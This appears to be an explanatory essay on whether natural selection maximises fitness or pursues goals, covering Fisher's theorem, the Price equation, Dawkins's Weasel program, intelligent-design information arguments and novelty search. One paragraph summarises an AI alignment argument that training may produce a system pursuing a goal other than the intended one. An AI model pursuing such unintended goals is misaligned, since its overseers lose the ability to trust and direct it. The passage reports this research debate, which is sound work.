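The population in the table looks goal-directed by Ernest Nagel's behavioural standard, because it reaches the same end state from any mixed starting point and returns to it if someone adds cooperators. But its goal would then have to be universal defection, the state in which its average fitness is lowest. Garson, in *Ageing and the Goal of Evolution*, finds it hard to see what natural selection as such would be persisting towards, and doubts that it is the kind of thing that can have a goal.

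### What "maximises fitness" can mean

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch distinguishes four claims that biologists conflate. Each claim concerns either the population's average fitness or each individual's fitness, and either where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves. None of the four entails another, and in the prisoner's dilemma some hold while others fail.

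| | At a stable resting point | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | The average is at a maximum. False here, where it is at its minimum. | Selection raises the average. False here, where it falls every generation. |
| Each individual's fitness | Every individual does the best it can. True here, given what the others do. | Selection moves the population towards such a state. True here. |

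Defection maximises an individual's fitness given what the others do, so universal defection is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which everyone is making the best response to everyone else. An ecologist who asks what a fitness-maximising individual would do in this population will correctly predict defection, whereas asking what selection would do if it wanted a fitter population leads to the wrong prediction, cooperation. The example therefore favours treating organisms as agents (type 1 agential thinking) over treating selection as one (type 2).

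Universal defection is also the kind of stable state for which Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, defends selected-effect functions. Defection can therefore have a function even though its spread left the whole population worse off.

The claims about individuals fail in other cases. In sickle-cell disease, the population stays at an equilibrium where many people lack the best available combination of traits. In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, the types displace one another in a cycle. Selection operates throughout, but Birch points out that the successive changes don't add up to any improvement.

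### Wright's landscape

Much of the intuition that selection climbs comes from a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1932. Imagine a landscape in which each position is a possible mix of gene frequencies and the height is the population's average fitness at that mix. Selection pushes the population uphill to the nearest peak. It may stop on a low peak, because to reach a higher one it would first have to cross a valley. (Wright originally placed individual genotypes on the map, so that a population was a cloud of points. Textbooks now usually draw it as a single point.)

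For the prisoner's dilemma the landscape is the curve 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which rises all the way from universal defection to universal cooperation. The population walks down it. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* gives a formula that shows why. The slope of the landscape is the sum of two quantities:

slope = (cooperator's score − defector's score) + (average effect of *x* on everyone's score).

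At *x* = 0.9 the slope of average fitness is −1.9 + 3.1 = 1.2. It is positive because cooperators raise everyone's score, which contributes the 3.1. But only the difference between the two types' scores, −1.9, affects which type leaves more offspring, so selection favours defectors and moves the population down the slope. If scores did not depend on *x*, the 3.1 would be zero, and selection would move the population up the slope.

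The population can still be described as climbing if the landscape is redrawn with every score fixed at its present value. At *x* = 0.9, this landscape is the straight line 4.6 − 1.9*x*, which rises towards defection, and selection moves the population up it from 2.89 to 3.00. But there are then fewer cooperators to meet, which lowers the whole line, so the population's actual average fitness falls to 2.82. Birch compares selection to someone who pushes the population uphill with one hand and reshapes the landscape with the other. Wright knew that selection can lower average fitness when scores depend on frequencies, but the picture of a population climbing a landscape became better known than this exception.

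### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in the late 1960s, found a way to keep the push and the reshaping apart. His equation gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

Δ*p̄* = [Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + E(*w*ᵢ Δ*p*ᵢ)] / *w̄*.

Here *w*ᵢ is the number of offspring that individual *i* leaves, *p*ᵢ is its trait value, Δ*p*ᵢ is the average difference in that value between its offspring and itself, and *w̄* is the average number of offspring. The covariance term (Cov) measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term (E) measures transmission. It is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent leaves.

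Let the trait be cooperation, with *p* = 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors. At *x* = 0.9 the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.7 − 4.6) = −0.171. Dividing by the mean fitness, 2.89, gives −0.059, which is the entire fall in *x* from 0.900 to 0.841. The transmission term is zero because offspring behave as their parents did. If mutation turned one in a hundred of the cooperators' offspring into defectors, the transmission term would lower *x* by another 0.008.

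If the trait is fitness itself, its covariance with fitness is the variance of fitness, 0.325. Dividing this by the average fitness, 2.89, gives a gain of 0.112. The transmission term is no longer zero, because the offspring of both cooperators and defectors do worse than their parents. A cooperator has 2.7 offspring, for example, but each of those leaves only 2.52. The transmission term is −0.187, so the total change is −0.075, which matches the observed fall in average fitness.

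The same arithmetic accounts for the walking robots' half-metre gain, which nothing offset because each robot's distance was fixed. The equation holds for every population, whether its average is rising or falling, so it gives no reason to expect either.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Biologists have often cited a theorem that R. A. Fisher published in 1930 as proof that selection raises average fitness. Fisher called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In a version for separate generations, it is

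change in average fitness due to selection = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness.

The additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness explained by giving each gene a fixed average effect and adding up the effects. A variance is never negative, so the change on the left can't be negative either. Wright and others took that change to be the total change in average fitness. Under that reading the theorem is false, because average fitness falls in some populations, including one that Fisher himself had constructed.

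In 1972 Price proposed that Fisher had meant only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if gene frequencies shifted but every gene's average effect stayed the same. The mathematician Warren Ewens brought this reading to the attention of population geneticists in 1989. In the prisoner's dilemma population, where each organism has one parent and one gene for the behaviour, this part is the gain of 0.112. The theorem is correct on this reading, even if average fitness falls every generation. *The purpose of adaptation*, a 2017 paper by Andy Gardner, recounts that Price was disappointed that the theorem did not "say more".

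Whether the partial change should be described as "due to selection" is still disputed. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) defends the description by dividing the total change into three components, two of which are Fisher's and one that comes from the way mating packages genes into offspring. In one of his examples, the three genotypes at a gene have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the population. In the first generation, average fitness rises by 0.007 if the organisms mate at random and by 0.022 if they fertilise themselves, but Fisher's component is 0.011 in both cases. Mating could shift the average of a trait like height in the same way even if all genotypes were equally fit, so Grafen does not count the mating component as selection.

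The remaining component covers changes in the fitness of a given genotype from one generation to the next, such as the 0.187 that the prisoner's dilemma population loses. Grafen excludes it because those changes come after selection has acted, and any measure of selection's effect should use the circumstances in which it acted. He also notes that if a population's size is fixed, the average number of surviving offspring is always one, however fast adaptation is going. By that measure, average fitness in the prisoner's dilemma would not fall, though the cooperators would vanish just as quickly. He concludes that the total change is a poor guide to selection's effect.

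Birch and Ewens disagree. In many cases, selection changes the average effects of genes by changing gene frequencies, so Birch counts that change as an effect of selection too. Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that the environment does not stay constant in the difficult cases, because selection changes it. Ewens prefers to read Fisher's component as the part of the change that can be calculated without knowing who mates with whom.

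The two sides agree on every number, and Grafen has a good case that his component measures something useful. But that component gives little support to the idea that selection has a goal. The defectors' spread caused both the gain of 0.112 and the larger loss of 0.187, and the component counts only the gain. It would be odd to conclude from the gain alone that selection aims at higher average fitness.

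Gardner instead takes the theorem to identify the individual organism as the agent and the maximisation of her own fitness as her agenda. He doesn't think it predicts perfect adaptation. When relatives interact, a modified version of the theorem makes the agenda inclusive fitness. The individual is at least the right level for the prisoner's dilemma. According to Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Okasha answered that Gardner was reading his own "agenda" into Fisher.

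### Results that do support maximisation

Average fitness does rise reliably, and stable resting points are peaks, when fitness depends on a single gene, each genotype's fitness is constant, mating is random, and genotypes differ only in survival.

Average fitness can fall even when each genotype's fitness is constant. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran constructed a two-gene model in which this happens and the population comes to rest far from any peak. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped the parent may harm the offspring, where it is combined with different genes. When fitness depends on frequencies, as in the prisoner's dilemma, resting points are rarely peaks of average fitness, and some are minima.

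Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project concerns individuals instead. He borrows from economics the idea of an optimisation programme, a set of options and a quantity to maximise. The options are the phenotypes (bodily forms or behaviours) that an organism might have, and the quantity is its expected fitness relative to the population's average. He then proves links between this programme and changes in gene frequencies. If all individuals have the best available phenotype, selection has no fitness differences to act on, and no available phenotype would spread if it appeared; the converse is also true. If all are equally short of the best, gene frequencies stay the same for the moment, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness, as in the Price equation.

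The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that no gene has an unfair advantage in getting into sperm or eggs, and that all individuals face the same problem. The 2002 version also ruled out social interaction and frequency-dependent fitness, and either restriction excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Grafen allowed social interaction in 2006 by making inclusive fitness the quantity to maximise. Gardner and John Welch later suggested treating the population's make-up as part of the environment that everyone shares. Defection is then optimal in any mix, but only as a best response to that mix.

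Birch's main objection is that evolution need not stop in the state Grafen describes. Suppose organisms with one copy each of genes A and B have the best phenotype, and everyone in the population is of this kind. All are equally fit and no available phenotype would do better, so Grafen's conditions hold. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AA and a quarter are BB, so half the population lacks the best phenotype. In the sickle-cell case, by contrast, gene frequencies are stable, but Grafen's conditions fail because people still differ in fitness. Grafen has discussed such cases and conceded that they call the meaning of the links into question.

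The biologist Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" addresses some of these cases. In this theory, a population makes temporary stops that depend on genetic detail, as at the sickle-cell equilibrium, until a mutation gets it moving again. Its final stop is a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts this, but whether a population reaches the final stop depends on how often useful mutations arise and how long the environment stays the same, neither of which can be determined mathematically.

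### What Okasha and Birch conclude

Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* reaches much the same conclusion. According to Wilson's summary, Okasha argues that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, so biologists who assume that traits are well adapted must support that assumption with evidence about those traits.

Selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, but some traits do come close to the best available. Birch proposes that those conditions, or something near them, may therefore have held while such a trait was evolving, and that biologists can look for signs that they did. He also defends ecologists who ask what the best behaviour would be without knowing the genetics behind it. They are betting that the genes would have allowed the result they predict, and this approach has produced many plausible hypotheses. The hypotheses do not amount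 to knowledge until someone has checked the genetics.

One argument in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, compares training an AI system to human evolution. It appears in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). The argument is that evolution "aimed" at genetic fitness but produced people who want other things and use contraception, so training a system towards one goal may likewise produce a system with another. One objection is that selection had no aim for humans to miss. The reply is that the argument needs only a selection criterion: genes spread according to how many copies they left, and the resulting minds do not pursue that outcome for its own sake. The reply seems right, provided that the criterion is success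 relative to rival genes and not the good of the species, which selection can reduce. It leaves open how closely training resembles natural selection.

### The "goal of evolution" in research on ageing

Garson traces the phrase and similar ones through more than a century of writing on why organisms age. In an 1881 lecture, August Weismann treated reproduction of the species as the purpose of life, and reasoned that an individual that has done its share has no further value and may die. He said he was speaking figuratively, but Garson notes that much of the explanation depends on the figure of speech. Peter Medawar wrote in 1946 that what parasites do after reproducing is "not on the agenda of evolution". In a 2016 article, Shalev and Belsky call reproductive success evolution's "ultimate goal".

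Biologists broadly agree that selection removes a harmful gene more slowly the later in life it acts. The metaphor suggests that this is because the old have served their purpose. The standard explanation, which Medawar sketched and W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1966, is that until recently few people lived to be old. Suppose that accidents, hunger and disease kill 5 per cent of a population every year. About 36 per cent then reach the age of 20, 13 per cent reach 40 and 5 per cent reach 60, so a gene that kills its carriers at 60 harms only one in twenty of them. Hamilton thought that selection would weaken with age even if fertility increased. (Wensink and colleagues have since argued that what matters is the small proportion of old individuals in the population, whatever the reason for it.)

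According to Garson, the metaphor also encourages the belief that individuals who can no longer reproduce cannot affect evolution. He quotes a 2011 educational article from *Nature* that tells students that a mutation will not affect fitness if its effects appear only after reproduction has ceased. Grandmothers are a counterexample. Kristen Hawkes studied societies in Tanzania where grandmothers do much to support their grandchildren. She and her colleagues proposed that menopause evolved because it moves women from bearing children to helping with their grandchildren. Two later studies, with data from Quebec and Finland, found that fitness differed between mothers whose own mothers helped raise the children and mothers without such help.

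The false belief reached teaching material, but it is less certain that the metaphor produced it. Medawar remarked in a footnote that a gene for grandmotherly indulgence should spread, and Hamilton suspected that old women had had some special value, so both men had the idea despite their vocabulary. Garson regrets that Medawar did not pursue it, but has no direct evidence that talk of an agenda was the reason. A biologist who defined fitness literally, as an individual's own number of offspring, could just as easily overlook grandmothers. Garson's proposed replacement may well lead to better hypotheses about ageing, but it is also a metaphor, in which nature intends the long life after reproduction for supporting the young.

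## Dawkins's Weasel program and the dispute over built-in targets

A program that Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) begins with a random string of characters and ends with METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* that the computer has in memory from the start. Neither the genetic algorithm on De Jong's curve nor the prisoner's dilemma population contained a description of the state it would end in.

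The line is 28 characters long, counting spaces, and the program uses 27 symbols, the capital letters and the space. It runs as follows.

1. The computer generates a random string of 28 characters.
2. It copies the string many times, with occasional random errors.
3. It compares each copy with the stored line and keeps the one that resembles it most, however slightly.
4. It copies that string in turn, and so on until a copy matches the line exactly.

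On average, a random string has one character in the right place. In one run that Dawkins printed, the best string in generation 20 was MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL, and the line was complete in generation 43. *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker* gives 64 generations for another run. There are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Dawkins estimated that the computer he used for Weasel would need about 10³⁰ years to produce the line by generating whole strings at random. Weasel took half an hour, and a version he rewrote in a faster programming language took 11 seconds.

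Dawkins gives neither the number of copies nor the error rate, so this calculation uses 100 copies per generation and a 5 per cent chance of error per character. When only one character is right, about one copy in 20 is better than its parent, so nearly every generation brings an improvement. Once 27 are right, only about one copy in 2,100 completes the line, so this step takes 21 generations on average. It is the slowest step, but its odds are still far better than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

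### What Dawkins wanted to show

People who doubt evolution sometimes calculate the odds against a complex structure forming by chance in a single step. Dawkins wanted to show that this is the wrong calculation, because selection is cumulative. Each generation starts from the best result of the one before, so partial successes add up. Weasel shows how much difference this makes when selection favors partial successes. It provides no evidence that selection does so in nature, where a half-formed organ would have to be of some use to its owner to be favored.

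Dawkins warned that the model is "misleading in important ways". It selects strings by their resemblance to a distant target, whereas "Evolution has no long-term goal". In nature the criterion is always short-term, either survival or reproductive success. In *good design*, a passage he posted from the book, Dawkins calls natural selection blind because it does not look ahead or plan and "has no purpose in view".

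The designer's goal is easy to identify in Weasel. Dawkins wanted the line, and the fitness function measures exactly how close a string is to it, unlike the scores of the evolved creatures and programs that people accuse of cheating. The strings have no goal, since they do nothing while the computer copies them. There are unusually good grounds for attributing a goal to the process, however, because the computer stores a representation of the goal and uses it to get there, which is what Okasha looks for in a goal-directed system. Natural selection has no such representation, so anyone who ignores the warning and takes Weasel as a picture of evolution will form a false belief about evolution.

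### The argument from information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, made the stored line part of a much more general argument. Both support intelligent design, the view that some features of living things show that an intelligent agent made them. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) begins with a point that their critics accept, that blind guessing cannot solve even a moderately large problem. A successful search must therefore use some knowledge of where the target is or how the possibilities are arranged. Dembski and Marks conclude that the programmer supplies this knowledge and that the algorithm creates none.

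They measure it as follows. Let *p* be the probability that a blind guess hits the target when all possibilities are equally likely, and *q* the probability that the search hits it. The active information of the search, in bits, is

log₂(*q* / *p*).

Each bit of active information doubles the chance of success. In their example, a lock has five wheels numbered from 0 to 9, and a thief has time for eight tries. A thief who knows nothing about the combination has 8 chances in 100,000. If the thief knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations are possible, and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. This is 32 times as high, which amounts to 5 bits of active information. The measure is negative when mistaken knowledge lowers the chance of success.

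For Weasel, *p* is 1/27²⁸. The program is practically certain to reach the line if it runs long enough, so *q* is about 1. The active information is then 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits, enough to predict 133 tosses of a coin. Dembski and Marks trace such information to the step that picks the fittest copy. They compare it to the children's game in which someone who knows where an object is hidden calls out "warmer" or "colder".

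Their own calculation is for a version of Weasel in which the computer freezes each correct letter and changes only the others. Freezing makes the scorer even more helpful, because a player who guesses all As, then all Bs and so on can identify a phrase of any length in 26 tries. Dawkins describes no freezing. Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, complain that Dembski had already attributed two steps to Weasel that appear nowhere in Dawkins's text, and that he did not correct the mistake after Elsberry told him of it in 2000. In Dawkins's version any copy can lose a correct letter, though the best of 100 copies rarely does. The mistake affects the estimate of the program's speed, but the argument still applies to Weasel because both versions use the stored line.

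In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) argue that even if a good search algorithm needs no stored answer, someone still has to find the algorithm, which is itself difficult. If searches succeed once in 100 attempts on average, no more than one search in 50 can succeed half the time, or the average would be higher. In general, if the average probability of success is *p*, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of searches can succeed with probability *q* or more. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves a related result, that at most 2⁻ᵇ of the possible search strategies gain *b* bits. By this reasoning, randomly picking a search that reliably finds the *Hamlet* line is at least as hard as typing the line at random.

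In biology, the argument is that natural selection could produce complex organisms only if something had already matched it to a suitable fitness landscape, and that this was most likely an intelligent agent. The 2009 paper mentions no designer except the programmer, but Dembski's announcement of it, *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009), presents it as support for intelligent design and points readers to its critique of Weasel. He was still applying the idea to the origin of life's complexity in the ID the Future podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026).

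### The no-free-lunch theorems

The argument draws on theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Three closed boxes can illustrate the basic theorem. Each contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. A player opens two boxes and wins by finding a 1. The first box opened holds a 1 in four of the eight cases, and the second holds a 1 in two of the other four. The player therefore wins in six cases under any rule for choosing boxes, even one that picks the second box based on what was in the first. The theorem extends this result to any finite number of boxes and scores. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores, every search procedure that never looks in the same place twice does equally well, so none beats blind search.

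In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, Dembski applied the theorem to evolution. He argued that blind search could never produce a complex organism, and that on average no other procedure does better. He concluded that either this average applies to life and Darwinian evolution fails, or the real fitness landscape is unusually favourable and someone must have set it up.

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, answers both halves. He first shows that averaging over every possible landscape with equal weight amounts to drawing the fitness of each DNA sequence separately at random. The theorem is then almost obvious. When the cards of a shuffled deck lie face down on a table, no order of turning them over is better than another for finding the ace of spades. But on such a landscape, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be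 as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Häggström observes that, given the human mutation rate, we would all be dead. Real landscapes are clustered, which means that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, and this makes it worthwhile to search near a good result.

Häggström argues that the uniform average gives clustered landscapes so little weight that no evidence could ever favour them. This is his reply to the possible defence that the average is fair because it includes them. If a scientist measured the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences from all over the landscape, and found that the members of each pair nearly always matched while different pairs differed widely, any scientist would conclude that the landscape is clustered. Someone who held to the uniform average would have to keep expecting just as much disorder in the rest of the landscape.

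Häggström answers the claim that a clustered landscape needs a designer by pointing out that similar causes usually have similar effects, and that science can often explain why. For instance, most single-letter changes to human DNA make no detectable difference to fitness because most of that DNA codes for nothing. Uniform distributions have no special standing as models of what natural laws produce, and they are seldom accurate.

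Wolpert and Macready's result remains useful to programmers. As *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains, any search algorithm does worse than random search on as many problems as it does better, when results are weighted by margin. It follows that all algorithms are equally good in practice only if one assumes that all problems are equally likely. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) considers it almost certain that Darwinian evolution exploits the structure of its landscape, and adds that this matters for engineers who apply evolutionary algorithms to "unnatural" landscapes.

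### What the 133 bits depend on

Active information also needs a baseline, and Dembski and Marks again assume that every possibility is equally likely. But the measure does address an earlier objection from Elsberry and Shallit, that Dembski sometimes gave the *Hamlet* line a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ and sometimes a probability of 1, because the program is certain to reach it. Active information includes both probabilities and measures the gap between them.

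The size of the gap depends on how one describes the possibilities. If Dawkins had added 26 lower-case letters to his 27 symbols, the same line would have counted for 160 bits. The programmer chooses the symbols in Weasel, but nobody chooses the set of possibilities in nature. Elsberry and Shallit give the example of water freezing on glass. If each tiny patch of the glass were equally likely to be icy or bare, the symmetry of an ice crystal would be extremely improbable, but the forces between water molecules make it routine. A large number of bits may therefore mean only that the process was wrongly assumed to make all outcomes equally likely.

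The same assumption produces strange results for fitness functions. Weasel's function gives each string a score from 0 to 28. Treating it as a random choice among all such functions gives it 5.8 × 10⁴⁰ bits of information, yet Elsberry and Shallit note that a few dozen characters of code can express it. Algorithmic information theory measures a thing's information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so by that measure the function contains very little. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) makes a similar point about Dembski's earlier measure, which is high for outcomes with low algorithmic information.

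Elsberry and Shallit also describe a program that finds a shortest round trip through the cities on a square grid without a stored answer, choosing at random among the many equally short trips. For 400 cities, their formula gives such a trip roughly 2,400 bits relative to a random ordering. The program is the same length for every grid and the user enters one small number, so on a large enough grid the output has more bits than the program and the user's input combined. The program does exploit the arrangement of the cities, as Dembski and Marks could point out. But if that counts as "supplying information," the phrase can mean setting a problem with some structure, which is much less than knowing the solution.

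The geneticist Joe Felsenstein and Tom English, a computer scientist whose conservation theorem Dembski and Marks cite, object in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) that the argument's average over searches includes searches that ignore fitness and searches that prefer low fitness. They imagine a creature with 1,000 letters of DNA that inspects all 3,000 sequences one letter away and moves to the fittest of them if it is an improvement. After one move, the creature is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to have reached the fittest sequence of all, even if fitness is assigned to sequences at random.

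That comparison favors the creature, because it has inspected 3,001 sequences. Drawing that many at random would do just as well, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. The comparison still shows that active information can be positive even when nobody chose the landscape. On a smooth landscape with a single peak, the gain is much larger. In the best case, the creature can reach the peak in 49 moves from any of 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points, inspecting fewer than 150,000 sequences on the way. Felsenstein and English attribute the smoothness of real landscapes to ordinary physics, in which distant things interact weakly, so most changes to an organism do not alter the effects of all the others. They add that whether a designer chose the laws of physics is a question for cosmologists.

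### Active information as a measure of purpose

Some writers sympathetic to intelligent design have proposed using active information to measure how goal-directed an organism is. One of them, Jonathan Bartlett, asked in a 2024 journal commentary how investigators can avoid making up purposes. Mind Matters News' *How Do We Know If Something in Nature Is Purposeful?* quotes his answer, taken from the philosophers Mossio and Bich, that a process is goal-directed if reaching its end uses the system's energy and helps maintain the system. Mind Matters News' *Directed Goals in Living and Evolving Systems* combines this test with active information. An investigator identifies a goal, then compares how often the organism reaches it with how often a random walk or a purposeless object would. If a bacterium reached food in 40 trials out of 100 and a drifting particle of the same size did so in 5, the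 bacterium would score log₂(40/5), or 3 bits.

This is a sensible way to measure success against chance, but Mossio and Bich's test determines what counts as a goal. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom far more often than a random walk would, so it has high active information about the bottom. It fails the test because reaching the bottom does nothing to maintain the marble. Weasel's strings have 133 bits and fail for the same reason.

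The Mind Matters News article then extends the idea to evolution itself. One of its examples is the bacterium *Neisseria*, which varies its coat by drawing on a stock of alternative sequences for a coat protein rather than relying on random mutations. Past selection could have favoured this mechanism, which would give it a selected-effect function. The article objects that an ancestor would have needed even more information to evolve the mechanism, and concludes that evolution requires some prior purpose. This objection repeats the search for a search argument and depends on the same baseline.

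### Stored targets and structured environments

Dembski and Marks are right that Weasel's 133 bits come from the line Dawkins stored. If he had stored a different line, the program would have found that one instead, so selection should not be credited with composing the sentence. Their request that people who publish simulations state how hard the problem is and how much help the program gets is also reasonable. But Dembski's earlier charge that programmers had "smuggled in" information hardly fits Weasel, because Dawkins printed the target and warned his readers about it.

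The argument doesn't extend to selection in general, because an environment can favour some organisms over others without containing a description of any of them. A cold climate affects which genes spread by favouring animals that survive the winter. But even someone who knew everything about the climate couldn't tell from it whether those animals would evolve thick fur or the habit of sleeping in a burrow until spring, whereas anyone can read Weasel's result from the computer's memory before the run begins. No particular result has to occur, either. Felsenstein and English observe that a species can flourish without ever reaching the fittest genotype available to it.

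Many simulations lie between these cases. In a later book, *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Dawkins described other people's programs for evolving spider webs, which score a web by the flies it catches and store no ideal web. Dembski found smuggled information even in a program that evolves antennas, in the function that scores their performance. The programmers did decide that good performance should count, which gave the computer a way to compare two antennas, but the run produced the shape of a good one. Tierra and Avida, in which programs compete to copy themselves, have no stored target either.

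## Novelty search, which selects without an objective

An evolutionary algorithm can work without a stored target or a performance score. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced novelty search, which copies the candidates that behave least like earlier ones, however badly they do at the task. On some tasks, it found solutions far more often than selection for success did.

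Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search to get round a problem that evolutionary programmers call deception. A fitness function usually rewards closeness to the designer's goal, but reaching that goal may require moving away from it at first. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens only when they push them together. In a maze, a robot scored by its straight-line distance from the finish can do well by driving into a dead end that stops just short of it. Its descendants would have to back out and score worse before they could score better, and selection removes those that back out.

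Deception here means that the robots with the highest scores now are not the ones whose descendants will reach the finish. Nothing in the computer is literally deceived, since the algorithm holds no beliefs.

### How the computer scores novelty

The experimenter first decides which numbers will describe a candidate's behaviour. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where the robot stops. The computer then compares each new behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they appeared. The score is the average distance to the *k* nearest of them:

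novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*.

Suppose *k* is 2 and robots start at (0, 0), with the finish at (1, 10) behind a wall. One earlier robot never moved, and two others got stuck in a dead end at (0, 8) and (2, 8). Two new robots now stop at (1, 8) and (8, 0). The first is 2 units from the finish and the second is about 12 away, so an objective-based search would favour the first. But the first is 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, which gives it a novelty of 1. The second is 8 units from the robot that never moved and 10 from the nearer stuck robot, so its novelty is 9, and novelty search favours it.

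The reward does not last. If both new robots stay on record, the next robot to stop at (8, 0) has neighbours at distances 0 and 8, so it scores 4, and the one after that scores 0.

Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15. A behaviour entered the archive if its novelty exceeded a threshold, which the computer lowered when too few behaviours were getting in and raised when too many were. The archive discourages the population from returning to places that earlier robots reached. The rest of the algorithm was NEAT, an existing method that evolves neural networks, starting with small ones and gradually adding parts. As a result, simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

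### Mazes and walking robots

The maze robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four that worked as a compass towards the finish. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT in three ways, choosing which robots to copy by novelty, by straight-line distance from the finish, or at random. Each run lasted up to 250,000 evaluations, and a robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the finish.

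A longer paper, Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), added two experiments, one in a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed and one with a simulated two-legged robot. The robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and its only sensors were contact sensors in its feet. Novelty search measured behaviour as the robot's position at each second, so two gaits that ended in the same place could still count as different.

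| Task | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs | 40 solved | 40 solved | 21 solved |
| Hard maze, 40 runs | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, 100 runs | 5 solved | 2 solved | not tried |
| Two-legged walking, 50 runs | 4.04 m on average | 2.88 m on average | not tried |

On the medium maze, objective-based search took about three times as many evaluations as novelty search (56,334 against 18,274). On the hard maze, objective-based search did no better than random selection. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from objective-based search covered 6.8. More than 40 per cent of the objective-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Falling forward immediately adds to the distance score, whereas starting to swing a leg rhythmically adds nothing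 if the robot then falls over. Novelty search selected for new ways of falling until the population had used up the easy ones.

### Whether novelty is an objective

One objection is that Lehman and Stanley replaced the objective rather than removing it. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) says that novelty search exchanges task performance for behavioural novelty. Lehman and Stanley address this objection in a book chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), where they say that an objective, in their field, describes a part of the search space where the experimenter wants the search to go. Novelty does not favour any particular part. What counts as novel depends on where earlier candidates have been, so it keeps changing, as it did for the robots that stopped at (8, 0).

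That difference explains why the population cannot stay stuck in a dead end for long. But novelty is still a fitness function, because it is a score that the experimenters wrote and the computer used to decide which robots to copy. Lehman and Stanley use the disputed word themselves in *Abandoning Objectives*, where they write that NEAT solves the hard maze "when finding novel behavior is the objective".

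The designers removed their goal only from the rule that decided which robots were copied. They still wanted a robot that reached the finish, and they checked every robot against that goal to know when to stop the run. They also gave the robots a compass that pointed to the finish, and they described behaviour by end position because, as they explain, what mattered was reaching a certain place.

The success of novelty search depends heavily on how the experimenters describe behavior. In one variant, they described each robot only by its distance from the finish, so robots in opposite corners could count as identical. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. Dividing the maze into 16 squares did much less harm, because this coarse description still kept distant places apart. The search took about three times as long but still usually succeeded. *Discovering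 and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) notes that experimenters have to tailor the description to the problem using prior knowledge of it. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the diversity achieved by novelty search depends on the practitioner's beliefs.

Attributing a goal to novelty search works fairly well. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* describes the algorithm as having "an explicit drive to continually discover novel behaviors". Someone who thinks of it that way will correctly expect the population to spread out and to leave a good solution unrefined. The description is misleading if it suggests that the population heads for empty regions, because, as Lehman and Stanley point out, nobody knows in advance how to reach them. Mutation produces robots without regard to where they will stop, and the computer copies those that happen to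 stop somewhere new.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that novelty search, unlike selection for fitness or random selection, kept favouring candidates whose mutated offspring behave in many different ways. The score did not explicitly reward this variety, but a parent with varied offspring is more likely to have one that does something new.

The robot's score doesn't show whether it is trying to reach the finish. It might steer by the compass, or it might make a series of turns that happens to suit this maze. Its selected-effect functions are a little clearer, though odd. If a connection in its network spread because it kept earlier robots off the walls and so let them stop in new places, then the connection's function is to get the robot somewhere new. Its function is not to reach the finish, because no ancestor was copied for being nearer the finish, even though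 the designers will use the connection for that purpose.

### Where novelty search fails

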